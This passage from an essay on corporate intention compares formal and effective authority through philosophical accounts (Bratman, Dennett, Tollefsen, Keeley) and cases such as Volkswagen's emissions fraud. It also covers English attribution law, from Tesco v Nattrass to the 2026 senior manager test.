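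A more revealing test is whether the organization corrects departures from the custom, such as through pay, promotion, budgets or discipline. At Western Electric, the men punished anyone who worked too fast, while the company's pay scheme rewarded speed. By this test, the limit on output was the men's and not the company's, which seems right.

The correction test looks circular, because one must know which acts are the organization's before one can say that it corrects anything. Bratman's web of rules offers a partial answer. One can start from undisputed cases, such as the accounts department acting for the solvent company when it refuses to pay a bill, and see which customs they support. If accounts would reject a bill for valves that the committee had picked without asking the engineer, the company's own procedures support the engineer's role. One department will support some customs that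 another opposes, and for these the test gives no clear result.

Mota and Morrison propose that an act is organizational if the people who perform it are authorized, instructed or expected to do so on the organization's behalf. This excludes a "lone wolf" who acts against the organization's interests. The word "expected" covers unwritten rules, but it is ambiguous. A committee might predict that an engineer will cut corners, and in that sense expect it, without wanting him to. The phrase "on the organization's behalf" is more helpful. It excludes the customs officers' bribes, however old the practice is, because the officers take the money for themselves.

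The best evidence that a custom belongs to the organization is probably that members follow it on the organization's behalf and that the organization's other procedures enforce it. It also counts as evidence if the custom has lasted or the organization tolerates it, but neither is enough.

### Four versions of the valve purchase

The four variants below differ in what people at the solvent company knew and wanted. In each, the custom is that the engineer may install valves without waiting for a test when the schedule is tight. The answers in the table are based on the details given after it.

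| Variant | Do staff treat the custom as binding? | Does it attach to the post? | Do people with formal power tolerate it? | Does the company correct departures from it? | Did the company intend to install untested valves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board knows | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Probably |
| No one above the engineer knows | No | No | No | No | Probably not |
| The written policy is for show | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
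| The engineer takes bribes | No | No | No | No | No |

Suppose first that the engineer tells the board about the missing test, and the directors move on to the next item. At this company a proposal goes ahead unless a director objects, so their silence is a decision under the procedure they follow. Nobody waits for a laboratory, so the plant restarts on schedule. The custom may be too new to pass most of the tests, but the company can form an intention about one purchase without having a custom for such purchases.

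The answer would be less certain if each director had only heard about the valves from a friend at the plant. Brown discusses a related case, in which one member of a university department sexually harasses another. Both know what happened, but neither reports it, and the department has excellent procedures for handling complaints. Brown argues that the department has no evidence of the harassment, even though two of its members do. By the same reasoning, the board may never consider a fact that all the directors know privately.

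In the second variant, only the engineer knows. The company customarily lets him choose suppliers, so it did intend to buy from this one. But no one above him had ever accepted an untested valve, so it is hard to see how the company could have intended to skip the test. Unlike Brown's department, this company lacked good procedures, and three managers signed the form with the blank section. A worker injured by a burst valve could reasonably complain that the company was careless because its own way of working kept it from finding out.

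In the third, the policy is there to satisfy the insurers. When the last engineer delayed a restart to wait for test results, the plant manager cut his bonus and told his replacement why. The staff now treat meeting the schedule as the rule and testing as a formality to skip when time is short. On a structure-based account that looks at the enacted structure, the company intended to install the valves untested, whereas French's test would have let it deny this by pointing to its manual. But as Brown's oil company suggests, a company might test its valves carefully whenever the insurers are likely to look, so even a good record of testing would not prove that the policy was sincere.

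The engineer in the last variant takes money from the new supplier. Nobody else knows, and the company would dismiss him if it found out, so the bribery is his alone. It is harder to say whether the company intended the purchase. Bratman could say that it still intended to buy the valves, since the order came through the usual route and everyone acted on it. Mota and Morrison would have to decide whether an engineer who is authorized to choose suppliers becomes a lone wolf when he takes a bribe to choose one. It seems best to say that he abused a real power to commit the company. On this view, the company intended to buy from the supplier he named, but did not intend to enrich him or to skip the test.

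### Who knew at Volkswagen

The real case of Volkswagen's emissions fraud has features of several of these variants. The company sold diesel cars with software that detected official tests and made the cars' emissions look lower than they were on the road. The fraud became public in 2015. Under French's policy rule, the company probably would not count as having intended the fraud, since no car maker has an official policy of deceiving regulators.

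In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and accepted a statement of facts. According to that statement, some engineers objected to the software in 2006, and a senior manager in engine development decided to go ahead and told them not to get caught. Strudler describes the people who carried out the fraud as corporate officers and employees acting in their official capacities under the direction of management, not as rogues, and also stresses that they hid the fraud from the vast majority of the workforce.

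It is less clear how far up the knowledge went. *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) reports that the final criminal trial, of six former Volkswagen executives and employees, opened in Braunschweig in November 2026. *VW-Dieselskandal*, a German news report from the same month, notes that the question of responsibility remains unresolved.

Within engine development, the practice does well on all the tests. It lasted through several generations of cars, people with formal power backed it, and a manager used ordinary authority to overrule those who objected. The engineers were acting on the company's behalf, since they were trying to help sell Volkswagen's cars. In these respects the department resembled the solvent company whose safety policy was for show.

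Whether Volkswagen as a whole intended the deception depends largely on what the management board would have done if the software had come before it. A board leaves most technical decisions to others, so a decision about engines can be the company's even if the board doesn't know about it. If the directors knew, or would have let the software pass, it is reasonable to say that Volkswagen intended to deceive the regulators. If they would have stopped it, the decision took effect only because people hid it from colleagues whose job was to refuse it. In that case Volkswagen looks more like the company with the bribed engineer, except that its engineers were cheating for the company's benefit.

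### Small groups inside the firm

Strudler thinks that even the most damaging answer about the board would not make Volkswagen itself the agent. He asks which people make up the group that committed the fraud. The group cannot be management alone, because blaming the company would then add nothing to blaming the managers. So it has to include the workforce, most of whom had nothing to do with the fraud.

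He compares the company to a ship that three pirates have seized. They agree to turn south, and one of them turns the wheel while the enslaved crew scrub the deck. The pirates may be a group agent, but the group that turned the ship does not include the crew, who neither took part in the decision nor authorized it. A worker who installs seats at Volkswagen has a similar relation to the fraud.

Philip Pettit has suggested that commitment binds employees to the company, because they agree to stand behind what its spokespersons say. Strudler answers that an electrician at Volkswagen accepts orders about wiring and has no reason to promise anything more. Workers might hate what their employer does, and even protest against it in public, but stay because they need the money.

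Bratman's penumbra is meant to include such workers without requiring any commitment. They need only act for reasons that the people in the kernel have given them and cooperate at least minimally with the organization's rules. Strudler objects that this also describes outsiders. Gustav, the contractor who trims Volkswagen's trees, gets his instructions from the company, checks in with its security staff and deals with its finance office. If he is not part of the agent, Strudler sees no reason to include the seat installer. Managers are different because they negotiate with each other and help decide what the company should do. Strudler therefore concludes that, on Bratman's theory, the firm contains several small group agents, none of which is Volkswagen. There might be one in accounting, another in research, and one made up of the managers and engineers behind the fraud.

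Strudler uses Volkswagen as an example even though German law gives workers a say in how companies are run. He doubts that this gives them much real control, and adds that few large companies elsewhere have anything like it.

The best reply rejects Strudler's demand to identify the group's members. List compares a group agent to a person. Someone's visual cortex and muscles contribute to her actions but are not the agents of them, and it would be a mistake to ask which of them joined in her decision. List argues that a true group agent's actions likewise belong to the group as a whole and not to its members. The seat installer can then be part of how Volkswagen works without being party to anything it does. This fits the enacted structure well, because a structure consists of rules and roles, and someone can fill a role without sharing the purposes it serves.

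The reply also weakens the claim that blaming a company can add nothing to blaming its managers. Three judges can give a verdict that none of them believes, and a company's procedures can carry out a plan long after the managers who made it have left. List adds that individuals remain responsible for what they knowingly did as managers, directors or designers of the organization, so blaming the company need not excuse them.

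Strudler's point is stronger where a few people shared a secret plan they all understood, and their intentions explain everything that happened. To say that the company intended it too, one needs evidence that the plan worked through the organization's rules and did more than exploit them. List's analogy does not settle this. He requires an agent's action to be more than a reflex or spasm, and a fraud inside a company might be the equivalent of one. At Volkswagen, a manager overruled the objectors, which is evidence that the fraud was more than that. If other departments would have refused to build or certify the cars had they understood the software, that would support Strudler's view that only a group inside the firm was cheating.

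## Inferring a company's intentions from its conduct

Interpretivists think that a company has whatever intentions best explain and predict what it does. They therefore reject structure-based accounts, which agree that some structure fixes what a company intends but disagree about which one. For interpretivists, an organizational chart is good evidence of a company's intentions, but it does not determine them, and other evidence can outweigh it.

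### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. The player could take what Dennett called the physical stance and use the laws of nature to trace the machine's electrical state, which is possible in principle but far too slow. She could take the design stance and work through the program's instructions, assuming that every part functions as designed. Or she could take the intentional stance and treat the computer as a rational opponent with certain goals, such as checkmate, and certain information about the board. She would then work out the best move for such an opponent.

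Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict from the program, so a human opponent had to rely on the intentional stance. He defined an intentional system as anything whose behavior people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict this way. The definition leaves open whether the computer really has beliefs and desires. A player who prefers to speak of the computer's "information-store" and "goal-specifications" will make the same calculation and expect the same move.

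The method depends on assuming that the system is more or less rational, because a player who thinks the computer might do something stupid can't predict its moves. When a prediction about a person fails, we usually suppose first that he had not heard something or wanted something else more, and question his rationality only later. If he remains unpredictable, Dennett says, we may stop considering his reasons and predict from patterns in his responses, which is a kind of design stance.

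### From chess computers to companies

William Weaver used Dennett's ideas to support Peter French's claim that companies are intentional actors. Deborah Tollefsen developed the approach further in *Organizations as true believers* (2002). In one of her examples, gas prices are rising. An observer who supposes that the Ford Motor Company wants to avoid losing money on its large vehicles, and believes that fewer people will buy them, can predict that Ford will offer discounts. The observer need not know who sets prices at Ford or what that person is like.

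Tollefsen also uses the navy's official rules of engagement to explain why its ships sometimes open fire during a blockade. The rules are useful because the navy generally follows them. If its captains had quietly stopped firing in some cases where the rules required it, an interpretivist would look for an intention that fitted what the captains did.

This approach avoids many of the problems that John Danley raised for French. An interpretivist does not have to accept everything in the manual, or to count everything that happens in the company as intended. If the solvent company intended to fit out the engineer's boat, one would expect other departments to help, but they would not.

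Some of what companies do is easier to predict from their routines than from their goals. Suppose an electricity company sends a reminder two weeks after every missed payment, even to customers who have died. An observer can predict the next letter better from this procedure than from a theory about the company's goals. In Dennett's terms, the observer has switched to the design stance. The company's decisions about building power stations might still be quite predictable from its goals, so interpretivism can allow that a company has intentions about some matters and only habits in others.

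The prediction about Ford's discounts would probably hold even if every executive were replaced, which suggests that the observer has found something about the company and not only about the people running it. A ventriloquist's dummy is different. It can seem greedy and short-tempered, and a regular member of the audience may learn to predict its jokes, but the jokes are the ventriloquist's, and a new ventriloquist might well give the dummy a different character. Still, the observer could just be predicting what Ford's executives want, if car companies hire executives who want much the same things.

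In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002), Tollefsen argues that certain groups are literally intentional agents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives one reason to take talk of group intentions literally, which is that we hold organizations responsible for what they do. A tobacco company that loses a lawsuit pays damages, and we could not hold it responsible for a deliberate act if it intended that act only metaphorically. This reason is weaker than it looks, because courts also make companies pay for carelessness, which requires no intention, and the practice of blaming companies for deliberate acts might be mistaken.

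Tollefsen's version of interpretivism is more demanding than the definition in Dennett's 1971 article. In *Interpreting Organizations*, she argues that an agent must have a "rational point of view", from which it deliberates and which is a locus of authority and responsibility. This requirement excludes the chess computer, or at least makes it a doubtful case. It also brings back some of the questions that interpretivism seemed to avoid, because one has to know something about how a company makes decisions to say where it deliberates and who has authority in it.

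### Culture and the corporate mind

Other philosophers look for a company's intentions in lasting features of its conduct, but think these features guide its members as well as helping observers to predict what they will do. The Dutch business ethicists Muel Kaptein and Johan Wempe locate a company's intentions in its practices, and Castellano defends a view of this kind in *On Corporate Moral Responsibility*. Practices include the tasks, procedures, relationships, norms and values that belong to a company's culture and structure, and an observer can find them in what the members do. They include more than the enacted structure, since a general eagerness to please the chief executive may be part of a company's culture even if nobody would rebuke a colleague who lacked it.

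Castellano applies the view to Volkswagen, which blamed its emissions fraud on a small group and denied that it was a corporate decision. He answers that the company's culture led employees to cheat, citing its relentless pursuit of size, aggressive lobbying and misleading advertisements. Australian criminal law also allows a court to consider a company's culture. But a company's culture can make cheating likely without the company intending it. For example, a company may set sales targets so harsh that some staff are bound to falsify their figures, and still be dismayed when it finds out, because it wanted real sales.

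In *A Theory of Organizational Purpose*, Morrison and Mota use the term *corporate mind* for the long-lived beliefs about how the world is, and intentions about how it will be, that drive an organization's activity. To show why a corporate mind is useful, they imagine a woman who wants to build an airport that will take 40 years. Even if she is sincere, a cement supplier may doubt that she will live long enough to complete it, or that she can manage so large a project. She could name a successor, but the successor might lose interest. An organization can continue the plan as its members change, so suppliers and investors can plan around it.

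On this account, an organization's members need not share its intentions. A doctor who disagrees with her hospital about birth control must still act as if she shared its view when she acts for the hospital. Morrison and Mota describe an ideal type, an organization that succeeds in sustaining a corporate mind. They recognize that real organizations may hold inconsistent intentions or fail to get their staff to act on them. In such cases their account, like interpretivism, needs a way to tell which of its many effects an organization intends.

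### Keeley's objection

Michael Keeley argued in 1981 that there is no way to tell. As Ouyang and Shiner (1995), in *Organizations and Agency*, explain, Keeley separated three things that people tend to confuse:

- Goals *for* an organization are outcomes that people want it to produce.
- Goals *of* an organization are outcomes that the organization itself intends.
- Consequences are whatever results from the joint behavior of its members.

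An observer can learn people's goals for an organization by studying the people, and the organization's consequences by studying their behavior. Keeley claimed that neither kind of study can identify the goals of the organization itself.

Suppose a supermarket chain opens a large store at the edge of a town. In its first year the store makes a profit, employs 200 people, drives two greengrocers out of business and fills a quiet road with traffic. Keeley accepted that organizations produce consequences, and the chain produced all four of these. Its mission statement mentions jobs, but Keeley warned that such statements may not reflect what an organization really does. The chain's conduct alone doesn't show which of the results it intended either, because opening and running the store led to all four.

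One could ask the people who planned the store what they intended. Perhaps the finance director wanted the profit, the personnel manager wanted the jobs, and the regional manager had a grudge against the greengrocers. In a large organization such goals are likely to conflict, and they are only the goals these people have for the chain, not the chain's own. According to *Seeing the elephant*, Keeley concluded that nobody can separate what an organization intends from its other effects "without resorting to the intentions of participating individuals", and he thought that organizations have no intentions at all.

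Blunden (2007) makes a similar point about strikes. A strike may bankrupt the employer although none of the strikers wanted that. Blunden thinks it would be wrong to say that the strike was intended to ruin the company, even if everyone could see that it inevitably would.

Keeley proposed judging companies morally by how well they serve the people who take part in them. He feared that treating companies as persons would give them too strong a right to pursue their own welfare. In *Seeing the elephant*, Metzger and Dalton reply that this is a poor reason for denying that companies are moral agents. They also point out that a company could have a goal of its own even if its members had different goals for it, and that a business corporation must at least generate profits for its owners. This is a sensible reason to think the supermarket chain intended to make a profit. But it doesn't settle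 whether the chain also meant to ruin the greengrocers, since getting rid of competitors is a familiar way to make a profit.

Ouyang and Shiner object that Keeley has in mind a strong sense of intention that fits only human beings. French used Donald Davidson's definition, which requires only that an act be intentional under some description. The objection is fair about French but does not answer Keeley. The chain's act fits both "opening a store" and "ruining two greengrocers", and Davidson's definition does not determine under which description the chain acted intentionally.

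### What a company does when something gets in the way

A better answer to Keeley is to look at more of the chain's conduct. If the chain was aiming at something, it would probably persist despite obstacles, change its methods when they failed, and correct mistakes that took it further from its goal.

Suppose the greengrocers had survived the first year. If the chain only wanted a profitable store and had one, it could have left them alone. Instead it sells fruit below cost. When the greengrocers begin to deliver, the chain offers free delivery only in that town. When a clerk accidentally prices bananas above theirs, head office corrects the price within the hour, but it leaves a similar mistake on soap for a week. After the greengrocers close, the chain raises its prices and stops delivering. An observer could notice all this without knowing about the regional manager's grudge.

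The traffic is different because the chain would not try to bring it back if a new bypass made the road quiet again, provided that customers could still reach the store. So the chain probably did not intend the traffic, even if its planners had predicted it precisely.

The tests work only when one effect can occur without the other. The chain's conduct is good evidence that it meant to drive out the greengrocers, but it may have done so for profit or because ruining them had become an end in itself. To tell which, one would need to know whether the chain would still have tried to ruin them if doing so had cost more than it could ever bring in. Such cases are rare, so investigators read emails and question witnesses.

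Investigators can use what individuals say as evidence of a company's intention without treating that intention as nothing more than theirs. Keeley might say he predicted that investigators would turn to individuals, but an employee's diary can show how the company would have acted in a situation that never arose. His objection is more convincing if the diary shows only what its author wanted. If everything the chain did fits both aims, and the only sign of malice is a sentence in the regional manager's diary, the malice is the manager's rather than the chain's.

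The tests also don't show *whose* aim an observer has found. The men in the bank wiring room would do well on them, but limiting output was their aim, not Western Electric's. An interpretivist must therefore decide whose conduct to interpret, and the chart may help with that even if it is wrong about who makes the decisions.

Companies can also answer questions about their intentions. Morrison and Mota count "conversability" among the attributes of an ideal organization, since it lets an organization tell others what it believes and intends. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, make such exchanges central to whether a company is a moral agent. They ask whether people can resent a company, whether expressing that resentment to it can start a dialogue, and whether it can recognize the authority of the people who make claims on it. They do not take a position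 on whether companies meet these conditions.

Their example is the removal of David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, from a United Airlines plane in April 2017, which left him seriously injured. The airline first tried to blame Dao, which made people angrier, and then apologized. The apology alone is weak evidence of the airline's intentions, because a company has an obvious reason to apologize during a boycott. How it treats the next passenger who refuses to give up a seat would be better evidence.

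### When the units disagree

A person usually gathers information, considers the options and acts as one agent. *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (2019) argues that an organization is disjointed at each of these stages. Several departments form beliefs separately, often by different methods, and somebody then combines the results. *Organizations as Actors* (2020) adds that the people involved have conflicting interests and priorities, and that there are principal-agent problems, in which someone acting for others pursues private ends instead.

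In a hypothetical insurance company, the sales department promises to settle claims within a week. The claims department earns bonuses for keeping payments low, so it asks customers for one document after another. When a new regulation forbids two of its usual requests, the claims department invents a new one. The sales department, which is losing customers, hires people to hurry claims along. Both departments persist and adjust their methods. When the tests are applied to each department, sales seems to intend to pay quickly and claims seems to intend to pay slowly.

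When some employees of an insurance company hurry claims along while others earn bonuses for low payments, an observer should find out what happens when the conflict reaches someone who can settle it. The conflict doesn't show that the company intends both to pay quickly and to delay, and assuming so would not help the observer predict how it will handle a claim. If head office dismisses the people who hurry claims along and raises the bonuses for low payments, the company probably intends to delay. If it does the opposite, the claims department is working against the company. If head office has heard the complaints for years and does nothing, the company may have no intention about how fast to pay, although it still intends to sell insurance.

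Human beings have conflicting aims too. Someone may diet all day and overeat at night. Nobody concludes that she has no intentions, but it might be hard to say whether she intends to lose weight. The insurance company is a more extreme case because each department can remember, plan and respond to obstacles without the other.

The tests work quite well for outcomes that no one chose. If the damage to the shuttle's O-rings had stopped before the Challenger disaster, NASA's engineers would have been relieved, and nobody would have tried to cause it again. But NASA tried to keep the shuttle flying and overcame several obstacles to do so, including the warnings on the evening before the launch. An interpretivist can therefore say that NASA intended to keep flying and accepted a growing risk without intending it.

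The same reasoning applies to the small southern factory that nobody decided on. If nobody would have looked for another southern site had the land sale fallen through, the company did not intend to build there. Five years later, it may have come to intend what it first did by accident, if managers have hired local staff, moved equipment south and rebuilt the factory on higher ground after a flood. An interpretivist can explain this change more easily than French could in 1979, since it need not involve any new policy.

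A harder case is a company whose routines maintain an outcome that nobody wants. Suppose that pricing software matches every discount a competitor offers, and that each manager thinks another manager insists on it. The company keeps matching discounts and corrects any departures, so an interpretivist may have to say that it intends to match its competitors. One could reply that its conduct is easier to explain from the design stance. That reply depends on whether the company would change course if someone pointed out what the software was doing, and nobody can tell that from the prices alone.

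### How people judge firms with complicated structures

Most people who blame a company know far less about it than an interpretivist would want them to know. The container ship Dali hit a bridge in Baltimore in March 2024 and killed six people. Grace Ocean owned the ship, Synergy Marine operated it, and Maersk had leased it, so it was not obvious whom to blame. *Ambiguous Actorhood* (Knight and Goldstein, 2026) tests whether complicated structures like this protect companies from blame.

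They ran a preregistered survey experiment in March 2025, which means that they had recorded their main hypotheses and target sample size in advance. They analyzed answers from 802 American adults, each of whom read an invented news article about a financial firm, Fincorp, and illegal tax evasion through overseas tax havens. In one version Fincorp had evaded the tax itself. In another a subsidiary had done so, and in a third the culprit was a joint venture with a complicated structure in which Fincorp took part. Respondents then rated how far they blamed Fincorp, whether it had controlled and planned what happened, how hard it was to tell who was responsible, and how serious the offense was. These were the average ratings in Knight and Goldstein's study:

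| Who evaded the tax | Blame for Fincorp (1–5) | Fincorp's control and planning (1–7) | Difficulty of telling who was responsible (1–7) | Seriousness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fincorp itself | 4.62 | 6.48 | 2.18 | 4.11 |
| A subsidiary | 4.22 | 5.82 | 3.04 | 4.16 |
| A joint venture | 3.94 | 5.53 | 3.59 | 3.85 |

Respondents did not simply shift the blame to another firm. The subsidiary scored 4.31, less than Fincorp did when it acted alone, and no firm in the joint-venture version scored above 3.94. Knight and Goldstein also varied which firm the tax authorities were investigating. Even when Fincorp was under investigation, blame fell to 4.27 in the subsidiary version and 4.09 in the joint-venture version.

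The respondents may have been right to blame Fincorp less, since a firm that takes part in a joint venture may well have less control over it than over its own accounts. Knight and Goldstein changed Fincorp's part in the offense but kept the offense itself equivalent, so the lower seriousness rating is harder to justify, though they had planned that comparison only as exploratory. Blame stayed high throughout, and the average difficulty rating stayed below the middle of the scale. Tax evasion has no identifiable victim, and people might try harder to find a culprit if somebody had died.

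The experiment concerned separate legal entities, not a gap between one firm's chart and its practice, but it still raises a problem for interpretivism. In 1971 Dennett held that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behavior. If a company's intentions depended on what ordinary observers could detect, Fincorp could weaken its intention to evade tax by adding a few subsidiaries, just as a company judged by its manual could disown an illegal act by adding a sentence to the manual.

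An interpretivist can avoid this by appealing to the *best* interpretation, the one a well-informed and patient observer would reach, rather than a newspaper reader's. By that standard, people can be wrong about what Fincorp intended, and a confusing structure hides its intentions without changing them. But the observer would have to know who at Fincorp could have stopped the joint venture and whether the others would have obeyed, which are questions about effective authority.

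## How the law treats formal and effective authority

Most serious crimes require intention or knowledge, so a court that tries a company for one has to decide whose intention or knowledge counts as the company's. Lawyers use the term attribution for treating the act or state of mind of some person or process as the organization's own. Judges and legislatures have devised very different rules for attribution, some of which start from the official hierarchy and others from what people in the company actually do.

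### The top of the ladder

English judges used to look for a company's "directing mind and will", a phrase from a 1915 judgment by Viscount Haldane (discussed in a lecture published by Lincoln's Inn, 2018). In that case, a ship had run aground after its badly maintained engines failed, and the company that owned it could avoid paying for the lost cargo unless the company itself was at fault. Mr. Lennard managed the ship, and the House of Lords treated his fault as the company's own.

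Lawyers now call this approach the identification doctrine, because it identifies certain people with the company. Its best-known statement is by the House of Lords in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). In September 1969 a Tesco supermarket in Northwich had a poster in its window offering a shilling off Radiant washing powder, which normally cost 3s. 11d. When the specially marked packets ran out, an assistant filled the shelf with ordinary ones and did not tell the manager, Mr. Clement. A pensioner who had come for the cheaper powder had to pay the full price and complained to an inspector.

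It was an offence to suggest that goods were cheaper than they were. Tesco had a defence if the offence was due to "another person" and the company had taken all reasonable precautions. It blamed Clement, who was in charge of about 60 people, but the magistrates found that he stood at the bottom of a "ladder of responsibility" running up through a branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director to the board. They convicted Tesco anyway and fined it £25. The House of Lords allowed the company's appeal, holding that Clement was another person and that his failure to check the shelf was not Tesco's failure.

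Lord Reid said that the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers normally act *as* the company, while their subordinates only work for it, even if they have some discretion. Someone to whom the board delegates part of its functions with full discretion can also act as the company. Lord Diplock was stricter and thought that "the obvious and the only place to look" for the people who exercise a company's powers was its constitution, which meant its memorandum and articles of association and anything the directors had done under them.

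Lord Diplock's test is close to the theory that Peter French published eight years later, since both rely on documents that specify who may decide. But nobody had produced Tesco's articles in evidence, so Lord Diplock relied on Clement's place in the organization instead. He inferred from it, surely correctly, that the board could not have entrusted Clement with the company's powers.

The two judges also read an earlier case differently. In 1956 Lord Denning had compared a company to a human body, with managers as its brain and workers as its hands. Lord Reid noted that the directors in that case met only once a year and left the managers to run the business, and he agreed that the managers' intention was the company's. Lord Diplock took the case to be about directors who had their powers under the articles. On Lord Reid's reading, people with effective authority can count as the company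 if the directors have really handed the business over to them, while on Lord Diplock's their power must be traceable to the articles.

Tesco's paperwork did not always match what happened in the store. Managers had to check the special offers every day and record the result in a book. Clement's entry for that morning was "All special offers O.K.", though he had not looked at the soap powder. The entries for earlier days that week were written after the complaint. The magistrates still found the system proper. A sociologist might suspect that the book was for show, another case of decoupling, but the magistrates may well have been right, because inspectors visited regularly and one careless manager doesn't prove that nobody else took the book seriously.

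The member of Parliament Fletcher-Cooke objected to the result, complaining that nobody had expected a large concern to be able "to escape simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971). The minister replied that the decision had not significantly weakened the Act.

The doctrine can protect a company from liability even for what its most senior executives do. The Serious Fraud Office accused Barclays of fraud over payments to Qatari investors during the 2008 financial crisis. In 2018 the High Court held that even the bank's chief executive and finance director were not its directing mind for this purpose, because the board had kept the final say over the deal. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* explains that a directing mind must have full discretion to act independently of the board in the relevant function, and that no director qualifies automatically. No court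 convicted any of the executives, so there may have been no crime to attribute to Barclays, but the ruling would have protected the bank even if they had been guilty.

The identification doctrine makes large companies harder to convict than small ones, though there is no reason to think that large companies intend fewer of their crimes. A small builder whose owner makes every decision has an obvious directing mind, while a bank with thousands of managers may have nobody who both knows about an offence and has full discretion over the matter.

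### Whose knowledge counts for which purpose

The Privy Council took a more flexible approach in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), where the board really had not known what was happening. Meridian was an investment company in Hong Kong. Its chief investment officer, Koo, and a senior portfolio manager, Ng, joined a plan to take over a cash-rich New Zealand company and pay for the takeover with that company's own money. The group needed a loan until it could get at the cash, so it used funds under Meridian's management to buy a 49% holding for NZ$18.2 million. The plan failed when the target's independent directors put conditions on the use of its money.

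New Zealand law required investors to give notice once they knew they held a substantial stake in a listed company. Meridian gave no notice because its managing director and board did not know it held such a stake. The New Zealand Court of Appeal decided that Koo was the company's directing mind, so his knowledge counted as Meridian's.

The Privy Council agreed with the result but not the reasoning. Lord Hoffmann explained that a company's constitution and company law supply the primary rules of attribution, such as the rule that a vote of the board is a decision of the company. Under ordinary agency law, a company can also act through people it has authorized, as anyone can. Occasionally these rules would defeat the purpose of a statute, and a court must then work out from the statute whose knowledge counts as the company's. Worthington (2015) emphasizes in *Agents Behaving Badly* that all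 these rules are ways of deciding whose act or state of mind was "for this purpose intended to count" as the company's.

If only the board's knowledge counted, a company could avoid the notice requirement by keeping its directors ignorant. The Privy Council therefore held that Meridian knew about the stake as soon as Koo did, because he had acquired it with the company's authority. He did not have to be the company's directing mind in any general sense.

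This rule comes closer to effective authority than the one in Tesco, because it picks out the person who did the relevant job. But Koo also had formal authority to invest Meridian's money, and he abused that authority much as a bribed engineer abuses a power to choose suppliers. The Privy Council decided only that Meridian *knew* about the shares, and its decision did not depend on whether Meridian intended to help raid another company.

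The UK Supreme Court accepted in 2015 that attribution can vary with the claim. In *Bilta v Nazir*, liquidators sued on a company's behalf, alleging that two of its directors had used it to cheat the tax authorities and had left it insolvent. The defendants argued that the company could not complain of a fraud to which it had been a party. The court refused to attribute the directors' dishonesty to the company in a claim against those same directors. Lord Neuberger said that attribution must depend on "the nature and factual context of the claim". If the tax authorities had sued the company, the directors' dishonesty might well have counted as the company's.

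Most judges have followed Lord Hoffmann, but a 2021 post on the Oxford Law Blogs argues that his approach is unpredictable and gives litigants too little guidance, which may be why so many of these cases still go to appeal. A company may not know whose knowledge will bind it until a court has interpreted the particular statute.

### The senior manager test

Parliament replaced much of the Tesco rule with a test based on the role a person plays. From December 26, 2023, section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made an organization guilty if one of its senior managers committed a listed economic crime, such as bribery or false accounting, while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority (reproduced in Better Regulation, *Attributing criminal liability for economic crimes to certain bodies*, 2023).

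Parliament has since extended the test to all offences under the law of England and Wales, Scotland or Northern Ireland, with an exception for some conduct that takes place wholly abroad. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which made this change and repealed the 2023 provisions, came into force on June 29, 2026. A senior manager is someone who "plays a significant role" in decisions about how to manage or organize "the whole or a substantial part" of the organization's activities, or in actually managing or organizing them.

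The law firm Weightmans traces this definition to the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 and adds that a person's official title does not matter. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) likewise advises companies that the test is actual influence over decisions rather than formal reporting lines. A company trying to identify its senior managers would therefore do better with a chart like Melville Dalton's second one, which ranked managers by influence, than with its official chart.

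Formal authority is still part of the test, because the senior manager must also act within the scope of their authority. Lawyers ask whether the type of act was within that scope, because nobody has authority to commit a crime, and requiring it would raise John Danley's problem that a company could never act illegally. According to an article on Mondaq, the act must be of a kind that the manager could generally perform, or that someone in that position ordinarily would. A finance director who lies about the company's accounts meets this condition, but one who assaults a neighbor at the weekend does not.

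The test would easily have covered the chief executive of Barclays, but probably not Clement, who ran one of several hundred stores. It is less clear whether it would cover a retired founder who still telephones instructions to the board. He may play a significant role in running the business without having any clear authority, since he has given up his posts. He might have apparent authority if the company lets outsiders believe that he speaks for it, but probably not if he hides his influence. Courts have had very little time to settle such questions.

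The new rule supplements the identification doctrine, which prosecutors can still use. Under the new rule, they don't have to show that the company approved of the crime or knew about it, and the company has no defence that it took reasonable care. Osborne Clarke points out that a company may be guilty even if it was the victim of its own senior manager. For example, if a division head forges invoices to steal from her employer, the company might be guilty of her fraud because she was doing her job, though dishonestly. The justification for that result can hardly be that the company intended the theft.

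### Directors without the title

British company law has long recognized that people can control a company without a seat on its board. Under the Companies Act 2006, the word "director" covers anyone who occupies the position, whatever the company calls them. Lawyers call a person who does a director's work without a valid appointment a de facto director. A shadow director usually acts less openly. The Act defines one as a person on whose "directions or instructions" the directors are accustomed to act, and excludes people who merely give professional advice.

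The second definition, that of a shadow director, requires that the directors habitually obey someone, whatever that person's place on the organizational chart. In 2000 the Court of Appeal held in *Deverell* that a shadow director need not control everything the company does, and that the board need not be completely subservient. Real influence over part of the company's affairs may be enough.

However, influence alone does not make someone a shadow director. In the 1990s, a judge considered the case of a creditor who had set terms for continuing to lend to a company in trouble. The directors were under great pressure to accept, but they were free to refuse, and the creditor was protecting its own interests. Chester Barnard would probably have drawn the line elsewhere, since he thought that any order depends on the recipient's consent. The law distinguishes a board that agrees to hard terms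 from one that does as it is told. This seems sensible, though the difference may be small for a company that would otherwise soon run out of money.

The official structure can also shield the person in control. In the *Holland* case (2010), 42 small companies shared a single director, which was itself a company. Mr. Holland was a director of that company and made the decisions for all 42. The tax authorities tried to hold him responsible as a de facto director of the small companies, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that everything he had done was part of his job as a director of the corporate director. The other two judges thought this put form ahead of substance, and they were right if the test is who held effective authority.

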